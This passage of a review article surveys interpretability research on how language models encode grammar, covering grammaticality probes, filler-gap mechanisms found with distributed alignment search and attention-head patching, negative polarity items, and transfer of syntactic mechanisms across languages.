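Li and Kim calculated θ from example sentences in linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets in BLiMP. The probe succeeded on a set if it beat probes with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 13.4 per cent of sets in the smallest Pythia model and 94.0 per cent in Qwen3-14B. Probability was generally more accurate than the probe on minimal pairs. The probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of probability to 6.89 points above it, and the probe tended to be more accurate only in larger models.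 Which method was more accurate also depended on the set, and for some sets it was the same method in nearly every model.

They also tested directly whether the probe was detecting probability, by calculating θ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, taken from the bottom and top fifths of the probability range. A probe that tracked probability would then classify probable sentences as ungrammatical. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, and in some it rose. This is the best evidence so far against Katzir's claim that language models have no distinction between likely and grammatical, at least as a claim about what their activations contain.

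In another experiment, they calculated θ from one BLiMP set at a time and tested it on the others. The signal carried over to unrelated phenomena, though accuracy was on average 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon. The signal also began at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical. In "These dogs likes to jump", the probe detected no problem at "dogs" but did from "likes" onwards. Accuracy on single sentences was modest, averaging about 67 per cent in English for five of the strongest models.

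### How the three results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once one looks at what each group measured.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe reads | Links in a parse tree | Whether the sentence is grammatical | Whether the sentence is grammatical |
| Source of the probe | Parsed newspaper text | Ordinary sentences and damaged copies | Linguists' example sentences |
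| Where it reads | Every word, best layer | Last token, best layer | Last token or the error, last layer |
| Comparison with probability | Correlation across 32 models | Same sentences, 6 models | Same sentences, 25 models |
| Result | No clear relationship | Probe usually better | Probability usually better, except in larger models |

A model can detect that a sentence is ungrammatical without having a parse tree that a linear probe can recover. Li and Kim point out that nobody has yet connected this ability to parse trees or shown how a model comes to class a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical.

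The results of the two groups that probed for grammaticality differ less than they appear to in the table. All of Wang and colleagues' models have at least a billion parameters, roughly the size at which Li and Kim's probe begins to match probability. Wang and colleagues also picked the best layer for each model and let training adjust the classifier, whereas Li and Kim always used the last layer.

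A probe and a probability can also disagree because they measure the model at different points in the sentence. A model that reads from left to right assigns a probability to "are" when it has read only as far as "cabinet". The grammaticality probes use activations from after the model has read the verb, and mostly from after it has read the whole sentence. The probability therefore depends on how well the model predicts the correct form, while the probe's result depends on whether the model detects an error it has already read. A model could be better at one than the other. Gemma-2-9B gave the right sentence the higher probability in 71 per cent of pairs with words such as "any", but a probe of its activations told the sentences apart in 91 per cent. A low score on minimal pairs is thus weak evidence that a model has no information about the rule.

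None of these three groups changed the activations, so they cannot say whether the models use what the probes detect.

### One direction for many kinds of gap

Causal experiments have concentrated on filler-gap dependencies. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studied seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The constructions included questions such as "I know who the man liked" and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Each sentence had a partner without a filler, such as "I know that the man liked" or "It was clear that the man liked", both of which need an object like "him" to be complete.

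Wilcox and colleagues inferred from surprisals that models link fillers to gaps. But a model could pass their basic test by learning a separate rule for each construction, such as one for "who" and another for clefts. To test whether models do this, Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train a direction on all the constructions but one, then checked whether swapping activations along that direction worked on the one left out. They also varied whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what").

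The effects below follow from the published regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Each is a log odds-ratio (natural log) like the one in *CausalGym*, and 0 means no effect.

| Where the swap took place | Construction in training, same type of filler | Construction left out, same type of filler | Construction in training, other type of filler | Construction left out, other type of filler |
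|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun ("man") | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb ("liked") | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

Leaving a construction out of the training made almost no difference at the verb. An effect of 10.83 means the swap changed the odds by a factor of about 50,000. The direction at the verb might simply have meant "end the sentence here", so the researchers included a control in which the choice between a full stop and "him" depends on whether the verb is "ran" or "liked". The filler-gap directions had significantly less effect on this control and on subject-verb agreement. The models therefore use a shared encoding for these constructions, as linguists' theories predict and as the behavioural results had suggested.

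But the encoding is less abstract than the one in those theories. Replacing a person with a thing reduced the effect at the verb more than changing the construction did, although "who" and "what" obey the same rule. The encoding also transferred poorly to longer dependencies. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", directions trained on single clauses worked up to "nurse", where nothing in the sentence yet indicates a second clause. They lost most of their effect at "said" and recovered only gradually towards "liked". A test that averages over short and long dependencies would not show this difference.

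The experiment also did not rule out the possibility, raised by Lan and colleagues, that a model might just expect a gap somewhere after a filler. A general signal that a gap is still due would transfer between constructions too, and the sentences contained no islands that could have revealed it.

### The attention heads involved

Different components can produce similar activations at the verb in two constructions. Kumon and Yanaka (*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, 2026) therefore patched individual attention heads and feed-forward parts in three Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters. They used seven filler-gap constructions, largely the same ones that Boguraev and colleagues used.

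In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads in the middle layers mattered most in all the constructions. Early feed-forward layers process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later feed-forward layers turn it into a prediction. The same heads stood out in 20 sentences from real texts. The pattern was different in a control task that involved matching capital cities to their countries.

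Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and retested the model on BLiMP. Strengthening the heads improved the filler-gap scores, or left them unchanged where they were already close to perfect. This held even for kinds of gap that the patching experiments had not included, such as missing subjects. Scores also rose noticeably in other categories, including islands, quantifiers and words such as "any".

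Agreement improved too, but only in sentences where a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, as in the sentence about the keys. Kumon and Yanaka therefore suggest that the heads help to capture hierarchical structure in general, not only gaps. This is compatible with the weak transfer that Boguraev and colleagues found between filler-gap dependencies and agreement, because one head can carry different information on different occasions. So two abilities that a benchmark scores separately can depend on some of the same parts of the model.

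Pythia-1B acquired the mechanism for common constructions first. By training step 4,000 of 143,000, patching had nearly its final effect on embedded questions. At step 10,000, its effect was still below its final level on pseudo-clefts such as "Who the man liked is you", which are rare in ordinary text.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, asked how much text a model needs for this. They applied distributed alignment search to a model with the design of the smallest GPT-2, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12. Their results suggest that even with this much text, questions and fronted objects ("This robot, the student made") can come to share a mechanism, though it remains sensitive to the particular words. The model needed far more input than children, who show signs of connecting fillers with gaps at about 18 months. This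 evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion as Lan and colleagues' surprisal results.

### Separate routes for "any"

Words such as "any" and "ever" are called negative polarity items because they need a suitable context, typically a negative one. A sentence can begin with "No student has liked any" but not with "The student has liked any". Questions, conditionals, "only" and superlatives also allow these words. Some linguists have tried to explain all these contexts by a single property of meaning, and a 2021 study by Jumelet and colleagues concluded that a small LSTM did treat the contexts uniformly.

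Kumon and Yanaka tested eight contexts that allow words like "any" and found no common mechanism in their models. Information from "No" reached the later words in earlier layers than information from other contexts did. The models relied most on different attention layers and feed-forward parts for conditionals than for superlatives. BLiMP groups its test sets on these words under one heading, but a good average there is not evidence that a model has one general rule for "any".

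The negative result comes from patching components, which shows that the contexts take different routes through the model. Those routes could still produce similar encodings in the running vector, and distributed alignment search might find them. Kumon and Yanaka compared the two methods only on filler-gap dependencies.

That comparison also gave reason for caution about distributed alignment search. The researchers trained directions on one vocabulary and sentence template, then tested them on another template with entirely different words. The directions largely failed, while patching gave the same pattern of results with both sets of words. The trained directions had apparently picked up features specific to the training sentences. Boguraev and colleagues kept training and test sentences apart but drew both from the same templates, so some of the transfer they measured may depend on shared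 words. Their main conclusion is better supported than their exact figures, because Kumon and Yanaka reached the same conclusion with a method that involves no training.

### Transfer between languages

In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues extended the question beyond English in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained directions in one language and tested them in others, using four models with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters: mGPT, Tiny Aya and two versions of Llama 3.2. The study covered 15 languages, with subject-verb agreement tested in 12, pronoun gender in 13 and filler-gap dependencies in seven.

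For example, a direction trained to switch between "is" and "are" after "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" was then used on the Italian equivalents, where the choice is between "è" and "sono". Directions transferred significantly better between languages than to unrelated constructions or to a control that paired the same sentences with arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give". This was true of all three constructions and all four models.

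Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. When grammatical distance rose by one standard deviation, the effect fell by 0.43 to 0.58 for agreement, by 0.32 to 0.50 for pronouns and by 0.54 to 1.04 for filler-gap dependencies, depending on the position in the sentence. These are again natural logarithms, so the largest fall reduced the change in the odds to about a third of what it would otherwise have been. Related languages also share words and tokens, and the researchers could not separate these influences from that of grammar.

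Following Kumon and Yanaka, they also replaced the output words, for example testing a direction trained on "is" and "are" with "has" and "have". The agreement directions passed this test. The filler-gap directions had larger effects on the new words than on the arbitrary ones, but at most positions the difference was not statistically significant. So there is good evidence that models reuse an encoding of number across languages, and weaker evidence that they do the same for gaps. Passing the same grammar test in two languages would not have shown that a model reuses either encoding.

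### Where the internal studies depend on tests

All these experiments needed behavioural tests at several stages. Researchers first have to know that a model can do the task, since there is no point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability it lacks. Li and Kim chose models that score above chance on BLiMP. In the multilingual study, Boguraev and colleagues compared surprisals in 128 combinations of model, language and construction, and found at least 90 per cent accuracy in 115 of them. They then trained their directions only on items that the model got right. The directions therefore describe how a model succeeds, and may reveal little about its errors.

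The output also determines whether an intervention counts as a success. The effects in the tables are changes in the probabilities of words, so they raise the same problems as any other test based on probabilities. Kumon and Yanaka ran into one with "any". Researchers usually compare the two words that compete for the same place, such as "is" and "are". But "some" can follow both "No student has liked" and "The student has liked", so the competition between "any" and "some" says little about grammar. They instead compared the probability of "any" in the two contexts:

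effect = log [ P(any | No) / P(any | The) × P′(any | The) / P′(any | No) ]

Suppose "any" has a probability of 0.02 after "No student has liked" and 0.001 after "The student has liked". If swapping an attention head's output between the two sentences changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.002, the effect is log (20 × 0.2), or about 1.4. A complete exchange of the two probabilities would give log (20 × 20), or about 6. An unsuitable comparison could make the same head look more or less important than it is, even if the researchers patched it carefully.

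Tests can also check a mechanism that someone has already found. When Kumon and Yanaka strengthened their three heads, they used BLiMP to see whether the heads mattered beyond the sentences they had constructed. They kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens so that length could not distort the result. They also tried the corresponding heads of a Gemma 3 model on HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another and is designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. Accuracy rose from 52.3 to 54.9 per cent when they multiplied the heads' output by 1.5, and fell to 51.6 per cent when they multiplied it by 0.8. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the heads influence performance on the task, but even strengthening them leaves the model only slightly above chance.
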